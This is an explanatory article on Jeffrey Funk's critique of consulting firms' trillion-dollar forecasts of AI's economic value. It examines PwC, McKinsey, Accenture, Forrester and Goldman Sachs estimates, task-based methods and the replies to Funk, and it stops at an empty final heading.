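# Jeffrey Funk's critique of consulting firms' forecasts of AI's economic value

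## Which forecasts did Funk attack, and how were they calculated?

In the mid-2010s, consulting firms began publishing estimates that artificial intelligence would add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and retired professor of technology management, has argued since the late 2010s that the evidence for these estimates is weak. He calls them hype, meaning claims about a technology's economic promise that go beyond the evidence from actual use.

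Funk wrote a doctoral dissertation on the economics of robotics and AI in the early 1980s, as he recalled in *AI and Economic Productivity* (2019), an IEEE Spectrum article. He later taught at Kobe University, Hitotsubashi University and the National University of Singapore. In Singapore he taught a course on the economics of new technologies for seven years, according to the author's note to his *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019). In October 2019, Mind Matters' *If Big Tech Were Spinning Its Wheels, Would We Know?* described him as a consultant "recently retired" from Singapore.

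Funk's Spectrum article names forecasts from PwC, McKinsey and Accenture. In 2021 he and the economist Gary Smith added Forrester to the list in a Slate article that The Wire Science republished.

### The forecasts one by one

The largest figure came from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. In *Sizing the prize*, published in June 2017, PwC estimated that world GDP could be up to 14% higher in 2030 with AI than without it, an extra $15.7 trillion in that year alone. Funk and Smith date the forecast to 2016, perhaps because PwC stated its dollar values in 2016 prices, but the error doesn't affect their argument.

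PwC's $15.7 trillion is a 14% increase over what it expected the world to produce in 2030 without the new AI, which implies a baseline of about $112 trillion (15.7 ÷ 0.14). *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), PwC's technical report behind the forecast, puts the baseline at about $114 trillion, up from $75 trillion in 2016. The two figures differ because the unrounded increase is 13.8%. With the increase, the world economy would grow by about 4% a year instead of 3%.

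To produce the forecast, PwC's specialists and the German research organisation Fraunhofer first rated nearly 300 uses of AI by how much each could improve a product's quality, consistency or fit to the individual customer, and how much time it could save. PwC's economists separately estimated which jobs machines could take over, based on each job's tasks, and how much AI use raises output per worker. They then fed both sets of results into a computable general equilibrium model, a simulation of the world economy in which households, firms and governments respond to one another's prices and spending.

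More than half of the result, $9.1 trillion, comes from the consumer side, where people buy more because products are better or save them time, and new firms enter to supply them. Higher productivity accounts for the other $6.6 trillion. The consumer figure is the less reliable of the two. PwC's economists called product quality scores the hardest input to quantify, because they found little quantitative research to guide them. When they tested other assumptions, the total fell only to $15.2 trillion with a 35% cut in the assumed benefit to consumers, to $14.2 trillion with a late but steep uptake of AI, and to $11.2 trillion with uptake delayed so that the world reached the 2030 level in 2040. None of the three tests lowers the productivity gain from a given amount of AI, which is the assumption most exposed to Funk's objections.

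PwC told readers to treat the figure as the potential "size of the economic prize" and not as a direct estimate of future growth. Wars, trade policy or financial crises could swamp the effect. The baseline also assumes that technology keeps improving at its historical average rate, and PwC could not say how much of AI's contribution would add to that rate and how much would merely sustain it. If AI merely sustained it, AI could deliver everything PwC described without any acceleration in the growth statistics. But PwC was careless with this caveat. It wrote on the cover that GDP "could be up to" 14% higher, a few pages later that it "will be up to" 14% higher, and in a summary table in the technical report that it "will be" 14% higher. Funk also drops the qualification when he writes that PwC claims AI "will add" $15.7 trillion.

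The McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, published the $13 trillion forecast in September 2018. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *notes from the ai frontier* (2018), the figure is extra output by 2030, equal to about 1.2% of additional growth a year, after subtracting the losses of firms that fall behind and the costs of transition. The institute's own *Notes from the AI frontier* describes a simulation that starts from how companies adopt AI, how far they absorb it, and what disruption follows. The simulation covers five kinds of technology, which Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Long-Term Impact* lists as computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office procedures) and advanced machine learning. Netimperative reported that the institute assumed about 70% of companies would use at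 least one of them by 2030.

The totals from McKinsey and PwC probably use different baselines, although they look like independent estimates of the same quantity. McKinsey's growth of 1.2% a year from 2018 to 2030 compounds to about 15%, and its $13 trillion is 15% of roughly $85 trillion. That is close to world output in 2018 and far below PwC's baseline for 2030.

Funk also quotes a second McKinsey estimate from 2018, that AI techniques could yield $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year across nine business functions in 19 industries. That was about 40% of McKinsey's estimate for all analytical techniques, old and new.

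Accenture made the boldest claim about growth. In *Why AI is the future of growth* (2016), it forecast that AI would double growth rates in 12 developed countries by 2035 and raise labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, by as much as a third or slightly more. PwC's economists compared Accenture's method with their own in their technical report. Accenture adapted a growth model from the economist Robin Hanson and treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. It assumed that total employment would stay constant in the long run and that AI would reach half of its technical potential to replace labour. It then adjusted the pace for each country's capacity to absorb new technology. For the United States, this gave growth of 4.6% a year instead of 2.6%, which is less than double, and an economy 35% bigger in 2035.

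The Forrester forecast does not belong in this company. Funk and Smith write that Forrester, a market research firm, predicted $1.2 trillion for 2020, and that in 2020 it reported an AI market of only $17 billion. "Oops!" they add. But Forrester's $1.2 trillion was never a forecast of spending on AI. It was the total revenue of what the firm called insights-driven businesses: 40 listed companies and a crowd of start-ups, whose sales would grow from $333 billion in 2015, as the announcement *Insights-Driven Businesses Will Take $1.2 Trillion A Year By 2020* explains. Forrester's examples, in *Insights-Driven Businesses Are Stealing Your Customers*, include Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and Netflix, and the firm expected them to grow by using data to take customers from competitors. It built the total from company and venture-capital data supplied by Morningstar and PitchBook, according to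 Forrester's *Insights-Driven Businesses Will Make $1.2 Trillion In 2020. Wanna Join Them?*

The $1.2 trillion figure probably became linked to AI because Forrester included it in its predictions for 2017 next to a forecast that investment in AI would triple, and CIO New Zealand reported the two together. Funk and Smith compare it with Forrester's projection of a $37 billion market by 2025, which Forrester specified in *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections* (2020) covers only software, not hardware or consulting. Because this compares the total sales of companies like Amazon with the sales of one class of software, it doesn't show an error by Forrester, and Funk's case is stronger without it.

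Two more forecasts came out after the release of ChatGPT and after the articles in which Funk named these four firms. In March 2023, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, a gain that would build up over ten years. In June, McKinsey estimated that generative AI could yield $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, about three quarters of that would come from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

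### GDP boost, potential value and market size

These sums measure different things. A GDP boost is how much larger an economy's yearly output is with AI than without it. Potential value is what a technology could yield if firms adopted it widely, whether or not they are likely to. Market size is what customers pay suppliers for a product in a year.

Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for software that saves it $5 million of clerical work. Market size counts the $1 million. An estimate of potential value counts the $5 million, plus the savings at every other insurer that could use the software, whether or not they buy it. A GDP boost counts only the extra output that appears once firms have adopted the software and put the clerks' time to other use.

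| Forecast | Published | Horizon | Headline figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | June 2017 | 2030 | $15.7 trillion, 14% of world GDP | GDP boost |
| McKinsey, world economy | September 2018 | 2030 | $13 trillion | GDP boost |
| McKinsey, 19 industries | 2018 | none | $3.5–5.8 trillion a year | Potential value |
| Accenture | 2016 | 2035 | Doubled growth in 12 countries | GDP boost, as a growth rate |
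| Forrester | July 2016 | 2020 | $1.2 trillion a year | Revenue of data-driven firms |
| McKinsey, generative AI | June 2023 | none | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Potential value |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years from wide adoption | 7% of world GDP | GDP boost |

The measures can differ enormously even if no one has made a mistake. PwC's technical report contains both the $15.7 trillion figure and a forecast that AI revenues would reach almost $50 billion by 2020. McKinsey later put revenue from AI software and services at $85 billion in 2022, rising to between $1.5 trillion and $4.6 trillion in 2040, alongside an economic potential of $15.5 trillion to $22.9 trillion a year. Suppliers keep only part of the benefit of what they sell, and sometimes very little. Economists call this share value capture. Forrester expected the AI software market to stay small partly because vendors would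 build AI into existing products and customers would refuse to pay extra for it. Low AI sales are therefore weak evidence, on their own, against a high GDP forecast.

### How a task-based estimate works

Most of the recent forecasts use a simpler method than PwC's simulation. The forecaster counts the work tasks that AI could do and multiplies by the expected saving on each. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects the assumptions behind more than a dozen forecasts, many of this type. The simplest example comes from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If generative AI makes people who work with their minds 30% more productive, and their work makes up 60% of the economy, then output rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%.

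That sum takes for granted that the average gain reaches all cognitive work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, added the missing steps in a 2024 paper and reached a far lower total for the United States over ten years:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of those within ten years. 0.20 × 0.23 leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On each of these tasks AI saves 27% of the labour cost. 0.046 × 0.27 is about 1.24%.
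4. Labour is only part of what a task costs. With labour at about 57% of the total, the saving shrinks to 0.71%.

The 0.71% is a gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. GDP rises somewhat more, because firms invest more when production becomes more efficient. To allow for this, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply such gains by about 1.5 to convert them into labour productivity. The same factor would turn Acemoglu's figure into a GDP gain of roughly 1.1% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even 0.71% might be too high, because the early experiments on AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the productivity gain to 0.53%.

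Goldman Sachs's economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, used a database of what people do in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could perform 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to the middle of a seven-point difficulty scale, and they left out physical and outdoor jobs. They assumed AI would probably replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, and help workers in jobs where it could do 10% to 49%. From this, they estimated that 7% of American workers face replacement, 63% would get help and 30% would see no change. They also estimated that AI could take over as much as a quarter of current work, and that US productivity would rise by about 15% over ten years.

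Goldman's total for the United States, 15%, is nearly 14 times Acemoglu's, which is about 1.1%. Most of the difference comes from the share of work that AI takes over, which is a quarter in Goldman's forecast and 4.6% in Acemoglu's, a more than fivefold difference. The remaining factor of about two and a half comes from how much the economy gains from each unit of automated work. If Acemoglu's calculation used Goldman's quarter and kept his other numbers, his total would rise from 1.1% to nearly 6%.

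Briggs and Kodnani's estimate differs from Acemoglu's partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they asked different questions. Briggs and Kodnani asked what AI could do once businesses had widely adopted it, and their ten-year period starts only then. By their reading of history, productivity booms begin about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses use the technology. Acemoglu asked which uses of AI would be profitable within the next ten years. A reader who expects AI to have a large but late effect could accept both totals.

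Acemoglu's inputs are open to challenge as well. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a narrow basis for judging what language models can profitably do. Aghion and Bunel kept his formula but reassessed the evidence for each input, and their median estimate was a gain of 0.68 percentage points in annual productivity growth, compared with his 0.07. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept the 23% but counted about twice as many tasks as exposed and assumed the saving on each would rise from 25% towards 40%. It projected a GDP gain of 1.5% by 2035 and warned that the method leaves out better products and new ones. Such products account for more than half of PwC's $15.7 trillion.

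## What evidence did Funk bring against the forecasts?

In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute published a report on what AI could do for retail, energy, education and manufacturing, and a year later it covered a much longer list of industries. Many of McKinsey's estimates, Funk argued in IEEE Spectrum, extrapolate from what start-ups claimed about their own products. Four questions help to test an estimate built in this way:

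1. How large is the effect of AI where someone has tried it?
2. What share of total costs does that effect touch?
3. How much inefficiency is left to remove?
4. How fast were things improving before AI?

An AI product can cut a cost sharply and still save a company little. If AI cuts a cost by 40%, and that cost is 1% of the company's spending, the company saves 0.4% overall. A company that has already removed most of its waste also can't repeat the savings of one that hasn't. And an industry that already uses 1% less energy each year will use almost 10% less after ten years without any AI, so a forecaster who credits AI with a 10% cut has to show that it is in addition to the existing trend.

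### From one data centre to a whole country

McKinsey forecast a 10% improvement in energy efficiency in the UK and elsewhere. According to Funk, it based this forecast on the apparent success of the AI laboratory DeepMind and the smart thermostat maker Nest, both owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

In July 2016, Evans and Gao (2016) announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that DeepMind's system had saved 40% on cooling at a Google data centre. The system used neural networks to recommend how to run the centre more efficiently. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would not push the building past its operating limits. Google (2016) tested the system in a live data centre, with the recommendations switched on and then off. It reported that the 40% saving on cooling cut the centre's overhead,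 the energy used for anything other than computing, by 15%.

A rough calculation shows how little this could do for a country. The 15% is Google's figure, and the other numbers are illustrative:

- For every 100 units of energy that the computers use, the building uses another 12 as overhead, which makes 112 in all.
- A 15% cut in the overhead saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the building's total.
- Data centres use 2% of the country's energy. If every one of them matched Google's result, the country would save 0.03%.

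McKinsey's 10% is about 300 times as much. Older data centres probably waste more, but even if their overhead used as much power as their computing, the national saving would be only 0.15%. Switching off every data centre in the country would save 2%.

Thermostats could do more, because homes use more energy than data centres. If heating and cooling homes takes 20% of national energy, and smart thermostats save a tenth of that in half of all homes, the country saves 1%. Together, the two technologies would deliver about a tenth of McKinsey's forecast. To deliver all of it, thermostats would have to halve the energy that every home uses for heating and cooling.

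McKinsey could have made a better argument, though it would have rested on a plan without results. In 2016, DeepMind was starting to work with National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, on using AI to direct the flow of power across the country. That could have affected far more energy than the cooling of data centres, but by 2019 the talks had broken down.

Funk also spent three years looking for reports of important gains at other data centres and found none. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, since companies don't have to publish what they save on cooling. He also cites an insider quoted in The Economist, who said that DeepMind just wanted publicity. This is even weaker evidence, because wanting publicity doesn't change what happened when Google turned the system on and off.

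He then turned to smart meters, which record a household's energy use and send the readings to the supplier. The British government had cut its estimate of what a meter saves each household from £26 a year to £11, while the cost of the meters and their installation had risen. The US Department of Energy had invested about $4.5 billion in more than 15 million meters since 2010, and Funk saw little effect on energy use there either. These figures are a good reason to doubt start-ups that were counting on smart meters for large savings, but they are poor evidence about AI because smart meters can work without it.

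### Watson and the nurses

McKinsey also predicted that AI would make nurses 30 to 50% more productive, cut health care costs by 5 to 9%, and could save developed countries up to 2% of GDP. Funk and his co-author Gary Smith, in the article that The Wire Science republished, write that IBM's boasts about Watson had swayed McKinsey. Watson was the AI system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, and IBM later promoted it for medicine.

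The saving also depends on nursing's share of health costs. If nurses became 30 to 50% more productive, hospitals could give the same care with 23 to 33% fewer hours of nursing. If, for illustration, nurses' pay is a fifth of health spending and health spending is 10% of GDP, that would save roughly 5 to 7% of health spending, or 0.5 to 0.7% of GDP. Saving 2% of GDP would mean cutting health spending by a fifth, so most of that saving would have to come from outside nursing.

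IBM's Watson did badly in medicine. The Wall Street Journal published a cautionary article in 2017, and in 2019 IEEE Spectrum concluded that Watson had "overpromised and underdelivered". Soon afterwards, IBM withdrew it from drug discovery. Funk and Smith also cite a 2020 survey, by the Mayo Clinic and Harvard, of clinical staff who used AI software to help manage diabetes. The staff gave the software a median score of 11 out of 100, and only 14% said they would recommend it to other clinics.

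None of this evidence measures how much work nurses get done. Watson's failure removes one reason to believe McKinsey's forecast only if the forecast relied on Watson, and Funk and Smith quote nothing from McKinsey to show that it did. The diabetes survey shows that staff disliked one product.

Funk and Smith extend the argument to all the forecasts of about $15 trillion, which they say assumed the success of "moonshots" such as Watson, DeepMind's energy work and fully self-driving cars. This goes too far for PwC's forecast, because its economists started from ratings of nearly 300 uses of AI, and losing a few would not remove much of the total. But if the people who rated those uses relied on the same kind of early claims, most of the ratings could be too high at once. Such claims can be badly misleading. Google said its Flu Trends service was 97.5% accurate at predicting flu outbreaks,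 but the service then overestimated cases in 100 of the next 108 weeks.

Cost is another reason for caution about early claims. Funk and Smith cite a rule of thumb from MIT Sloan Management Review that for every dollar a company spends developing an algorithm, it spends $100 deploying and supporting it. Estimates of savings that leave out deployment costs will overstate the gain. Funk and Smith also cite a 2020 report in Wired that only 11% of firms using AI were getting a "sizable" return, though a survey from 2020 mostly describes firms that were still learning to use AI.

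### Tasks and whole processes

After the release of ChatGPT, economists began to measure how much faster people work with AI. In November 2023, Funk argued in Mind Matters' *Productivity Increase Will Take Time in the Age of AI* that they should study whole processes instead of single tasks. He complained that studies of writing with ChatGPT ignored the reader, who still has to spend time on an email or report that took less time to write.

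A company might need ten hours to produce a report and act on it, including two hours of writing. If AI halves the writing time, the whole process takes nine hours, a saving of 10% rather than 50%. If the draft then needs an extra hour of checking, the company saves nothing. A task-based estimate correctly includes the 10% saving but leaves out the extra checking unless the forecaster subtracts it.

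Funk discussed a study of strategy consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which the firm's own consultants conducted with professors from Harvard and Wharton. He wrote that even if AI makes consultants more productive, the economy gains only if their clients become more productive too. This is a real gap in the evidence. He also argued that strategy consulting grew for fifty years while American productivity growth slowed. This adds little to his case, because many other things affected productivity in those years, and Funk himself doubts that consultants caused the slowdown.

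Funk thought better of a study by MIT researchers in which customer service workers in the Philippines resolved 14% more problems an hour with AI assistance, because the customer decides whether a problem is resolved. But less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, so he would not assume that American professionals would benefit in the same way. He thought that programmers might gain more from generative AI than anyone else, but he argued that how well the code fits together matters more to a company than how fast someone writes each piece. He cited IT managers who feared a growing amount of software that would be expensive to maintain.

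Studies of single tasks can also understate AI's value by missing gains to the whole process. A hospital that gets its scan results in an hour instead of a week may be able to treat patients sooner and free up beds, which could be worth far more than the radiologist's time. Funk's argument is therefore more reason to distrust the forecasts' precision than to think them too high. Funk himself was optimistic about AI's long-run effect on productivity.

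### The 40 start-ups

For his Spectrum article, Funk also studied 40 American start-ups that sell AI, each of which was valued at more than $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million in equity funding. He found them in lists published by Crunchbase, Fortune and Datamation, and updated his data with more recent news. He chose the United States because it has the longest record of successful start-ups, so he expected its AI start-ups to do better than those elsewhere.

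| Product | Start-ups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic computing, including cybersecurity | 17 | OpenAI, Wave Computing, CrowdStrike |
| Automation of tasks | 8 | UiPath, Automation Anywhere, ZipRecruiter |
| Health care | 3 | Flatiron Health, Tempus Labs, Freenome |
| Financial technology | 3 | Avant, Upstart, ZestFinance |
| Transport | 3 | Zoox, Nuro, Nauto |
| Agriculture and synthetic biology | 2 | Indigo Agriculture, Zymergen |
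| Other | 4 | Orbital Insight, SoundHound |

Funk concluded that large gains in productivity were many years away. Almost half of the start-ups were building basic tools that other companies would need before they could develop useful applications. He put OpenAI in this group, three years before it released ChatGPT, and took its vague mission, to benefit "all of humanity", as a sign that practical products were a long way off. Seven of the 17 sold cybersecurity, and Funk treated their growth as a sign that doing business online was becoming more expensive.

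Funk thought that software to automate office work was the most promising use of AI, but he found little of it among the eight start-ups in that group. Three worked on sales and marketing, where a company with better software mostly takes customers from its competitors. One sold recruitment software, and another, Brain Corp, turned manual equipment into robots rather than automating office work. The other three sold robotic process automation, from which he expected gradual gains like those from spreadsheets and word processors.

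Funk's point about sales and marketing is a good one, and it applies to more than start-ups. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the software company and the insurer that gained them can both report a success while the economy produces little more than before. Marketing and sales are among the largest sources of value in McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI, so that estimate is open to the same objection.

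None of the start-ups on the list worked on housing, the largest item in American household spending, and only one was developing driverless cars for passengers. Funk found it odd that just three worked on health care, and suggested that Watson's failure might be the reason.

Two days after the article appeared online, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI (ACM SIGAI) replied on its blog with *AI Revolution or Evolution* (2019). The group objected that many of Funk's examples did not look like real AI, and that calling a product "smart" doesn't make it AI. It also argued that start-ups were the wrong place to look, because established companies and government laboratories innovate too. This is a serious problem for the study, since a list of start-ups could never include, for example, Google's use of AI to cool its own data centres.

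ACM SIGAI also thought Funk was asking too soon. It said new technologies take about seven years to spread and start-ups need time to succeed, so it suggested judging AI's effect on productivity between 2030 and 2035. But the forecasts ran to 2030 or 2035, so it was fair for Funk to ask about the next ten years.

### Do losses show that a product is worth little?

Funk admitted that his assessment of the 40 companies was "subjective", and he proposed profit as a more objective measure of their value to the economy. Only two of the 40 had become part of public companies, so he had few accounts to examine and relied instead on the record of technology companies in general. Of those that went public in 1980, 76% were already profitable, compared with 17% in 2018, even though companies were by then waiting longer to go public. He also cited losses at the two companies behind McKinsey's energy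 forecast. DeepMind lost $571 million in 2018 on revenue of $125 million, and Nest lost $621 million in 2017 on revenue of $726 million.

DeepMind's loss is very weak evidence of whether its AI saves energy. When DeepMind reduces the cost of cooling a Google data centre, the savings lower Google's electricity bill. DeepMind's accounts record only its own income and spending, including spending on research unrelated to energy.

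The problem is general, because innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings their innovations make possible. At that rate, an innovator who cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8 would charge $8.14, keeping 14 cents of the $2 saving and leaving buyers the other $1.86.

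Even that small share shrinks as competitors copy the idea, patents expire and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it falls by about 20% a year, which would take it from 7% to 2.6% after five years and to less than 1% after ten. Buyers keep benefiting from the lower cost. He estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total benefit over the whole life of an innovation, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% under different assumptions. This is an average, and drug companies seem to keep a good deal more, while farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits.

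Nordhaus also gives an example that counts against Funk's test. American computer, electrical and information companies together lost $8 billion in 2000, after several years of rapid productivity growth, and lost money again in the next two years. Anyone judging information technology by those losses would have concluded that it was worth very little.

High share prices are no better as a guide. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of the study, the roughly $6 trillion rise in technology shares between 1995 and 2000 was justified only if investors believed that the sector's productivity growth would triple, from 5% to 15% a year, and that companies would keep 90% of the benefit. Nordhaus calculated that if companies kept 7%, the same productivity growth would have added only about $410 billion to the shares' value.

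Funk and Smith's comparison of Forrester's $1.2 trillion with an AI market of $17 billion has a similar weakness, and it also compares the sales of companies like Amazon with the sales of AI products. Even if Forrester had predicted $1.2 trillion of benefits from AI, low sales alone could not have refuted it, because companies like Google build much of their AI for themselves, and that AI is not counted in sales. The prediction would be hard to believe if all the benefits had to come from bought software, since customers would have had to gain about $70 for every dollar they spent.

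Funk has a good reply to Nordhaus, though. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on an investment, so the innovators in his estimate keep their 2.2% after covering their costs and paying their investors that return. His estimate therefore explains why a company with a valuable product might make only ordinary profits, but not why it would lose money year after year.

Suppose a piece of software can save an insurer $5 million a year and costs $1 million a year to supply. Competition may force the supplier to charge far less than $5 million, but it should still be able to charge $1 million. If no insurer will pay even that much, the software probably saves far less than its maker claims. Otherwise, the supplier must be charging less than its costs, either to grow or because its competitors are selling at a loss with their investors' money. This may be true of ride-hailing companies,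 whose combined losses Funk puts at about $5 billion in 2018.

Once a company has stopped spending heavily on growth, its losses therefore become stronger evidence the longer they last. Funk conceded that start-ups need time and that Amazon took seven years to make a profit. Going by the founding dates in his table, 28 of his 40 start-ups had already had about that much time. But almost all of them were private, so he could not find out which ones were still losing money, or why.

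## Why does Funk think consultants, think tanks and the media exaggerate?

Funk argues that almost everyone who comments on a new technology gains if other people believe in it. He made this argument in *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in autumn 2019. His examples include AI, ride-sharing, nuclear fusion and nanotechnology.

### Who gains

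Consultants sell advice, and a company that is happy with its strategy has little reason to buy any. According to Funk, consultants therefore try to convince clients that new technologies make their strategies, business models and workers' skills obsolete every few years. He says the number of such consultants has grown fivefold since 1970, so more people now have this incentive. He gives no source for the figure, and consultants aren't necessarily less honest because there are more of them.

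Funk discusses think tanks through the McKinsey Global Institute rather than as a separate group. The institute's forecast of energy savings is his main example of AI hype. It publishes under the name of a firm that sells advice on the same subjects, so its reports can serve as both research and advertising, but Funk offers no evidence that McKinsey's sales influence its numbers.

Funk says venture capitalists have persuaded governments and universities to measure their own success by start-ups and the funding they attract. A university that accepts this measure has a reason to promote start-ups whether or not they make anything useful. University press offices also exaggerate research papers, implying that a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away.

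Business schools teach that established companies fail because they miss changes in technology, an idea Clayton Christensen of Harvard made famous as "disruptive innovation". American entrepreneurship programmes grew from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014, and Funk thinks they attract students by claiming that opportunities are everywhere. In *Blinded by the Hype* (2022), Vinsel and Funk saw a possible conflict of interest in universities that make wild claims about AI and jobs while earning money from courses on AI.

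Funk argues that news sites write positively about technology to get page views. Companies also pay for sponsored content, which looks like independent journalism, and he reports that they spend more on it than on traditional website banners. In a 2023 interview, Mind Matters' *Jeffrey Funk on AI, Startups, and Big Tech*, he said that supporters of a failing technology can keep it in the news by paying websites to publish articles about it, and gave blockchain as an example.

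But publishers can also gain from scepticism. Scientific American's blog network ran *The Downside of Tech Hype*, a shorter version of Funk's argument, in which he accused the magazine of publishing misleading forecasts.

### How a story feeds itself

Funk takes part of his explanation from the economist Robert Shiller, whose book *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) describes booms in shares and housing. When prices rise, journalists and financial firms offer reasons why they should. These reasons persuade more people to buy, which pushes prices up further and makes the reasons seem right. In a bust, the process runs in reverse.

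In Funk's version, other rising numbers take the place of rising prices. American venture capital investment had grown about sixfold since 2001, patents had grown about sixfold since 1984, and the number of scientific papers had doubled in ten years. Funk argues that people cite these figures as proof that innovation is speeding up, although they are poor measures of it. When the story attracts more investment, that increase then seems to be further evidence for the story.

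The story then spreads on social media among people who want a technology for other reasons, such as libertarians who like cryptocurrencies or environmentalists who like electric cars. They repeat it to one another until nobody asks about costs. No one has to lie for this to happen. This explanation accounts for the spread of PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast better than for how PwC arrived at the figure.

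Funk and Gary Smith found the same confusion of activity with results in the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University. Stanford had promised in 2017 that the index would measure progress in AI the way GDP measures the economy. In *Stanford's AI Index Report* (Mind Matters, 2020), Funk and Smith objected that the 2019 edition mostly counted things like papers, job advertisements and the 13,500 people expected at the largest AI conference. They compared this to the dot-com boom, when investors valued companies by visits to their websites. They wanted to know whether AI was raising productivity in industries where it had already had some success, such as advertising and online shopping.

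This is a fair criticism of counting papers, but the index also included the kind of measure Funk recommends. In his article on hype, he tells decision-makers to look for rapid improvements in cost and performance like those in computer chips. Training a large image classification system took about three hours in October 2017 but only 88 seconds in July 2019, making it about 120 times faster. Funk and Smith called this "a positive sign", but doubted that the improvement would continue in uses that need more than the benchmark's 93% accuracy.

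### Executives, boards and the work itself

In 2026, Funk added an explanation that doesn't depend on incentives. He argued in Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* that investors, chief executives and government ministers misjudge AI because they are too far from the work to know how well AI does it. An executive who receives a finished report may not know that an employee spent an hour correcting it.

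Funk cites a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article on how much time AI saves office workers. Two thirds of staff outside management said it saved them no time or less than two hours a week, while over 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight hours. The figures come from Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), a survey of 5,000 office workers at large companies in the United States, Britain and Canada.

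However, Landymore's breakdown in *Workers Say AI Is Useless* shows that executives and employees were each reporting their own time savings, so they could both be right. Executives may do more of the reading and drafting that AI does well, and Section found that staff who don't manage anyone had the least access to AI tools and training. The gap was much smaller among regular users in BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), where 42% of frontline office staff and 60% of leaders saved at least eight hours a week.

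Another result from Section's survey supports Funk better. Executives were far more likely than staff who don't manage anyone to say that their company had a clear AI strategy and that its employees widely used AI. The two groups differed by 31 to 53 percentage points on such questions. Here both groups were describing their companies, though not necessarily the same ones.

Funk also argues that board members are even further from the work than chief executives. He cites a finding from BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, that 61% of chief executives think their boards are rushing the adoption of AI and a third think their boards overestimate which human abilities AI can replace. These answers fit Funk's idea that optimism grows with distance from the work, but they are only chief executives' opinions of their boards, and BCG did not test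 what either group knew about AI.

Both surveys also come from firms that sell advice on AI. Section sells training and strategy, and a BCG partner responded to the results by recommending that chief executives hold AI training sessions for their boards. By Funk's own argument, such firms have an incentive to find a gap in understanding that their services could close.

Academic surveys give his argument less support. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, so most are not exaggerating what AI has done. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year.

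In the United States, executives predicted a gain of 2.3% over three years and employees predicted 0.9%, according to *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026). The economist Nicholas Bloom, who worked on the survey, suggested that either executives have fallen for the hype or employees don't see the full picture. He suspected that the executives were closer to the truth. An executive may know little about correcting AI's mistakes but a good deal about plans to reorganise a whole division.

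Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, come closest to a direct test. They surveyed 734 financial executives and found that the productivity gains the executives perceived were larger than the gains implied by the effects they reported on revenue and employment. The researchers think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up and does not yet reflect better quality, but wishful thinking would produce the same gap.

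### The published replies

Three replies to Funk's 2019 article appeared in Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2020). In one, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, who had written a book on technology bubbles, disputed his claim that better economic analysis would prevent hype. They argued that nobody can calculate in advance whether an untried technology will succeed, and that stories help raise money for risky ventures that sometimes pay off. They thought an economy that stopped making big bets might be worse off than one with a little too much hype.

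Funk argues that hype leads everyone to make the same bet. Ride-sharing companies, for example, raced to grow when they could have worked with public transport companies to design better bus routes. If he is right, hype may produce more failures without producing more variety. Goldfarb and Kirsch suggested asking how much of a predicted future depends on things that exist only in the imagination. McKinsey's energy forecast does badly on that test because most of the saving depended on uses of AI that no one had yet shown to work.

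Martin Kenney of the University of California, Davis, agreed with Funk about McKinsey. He wrote that new technologies give consulting firms' sales teams a reason to approach clients, whether or not the technologies turn out to be disruptive, and that nobody punishes exaggeration. But he also thought that innovators sometimes need blind faith to overcome people who tell them something is impossible.

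Carlota Perez, of University College London and the University of Sussex, blamed finance and government policy. She argued that low taxes on short-term gains encourage investors to treat new technologies as bets, while inequality leaves most people unable to pay for useful products. She thought better forecasting would help but would not solve the problem. Her argument explains speculation in start-ups better than it explains a consulting firm's estimate of GDP.

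### Motives and errors

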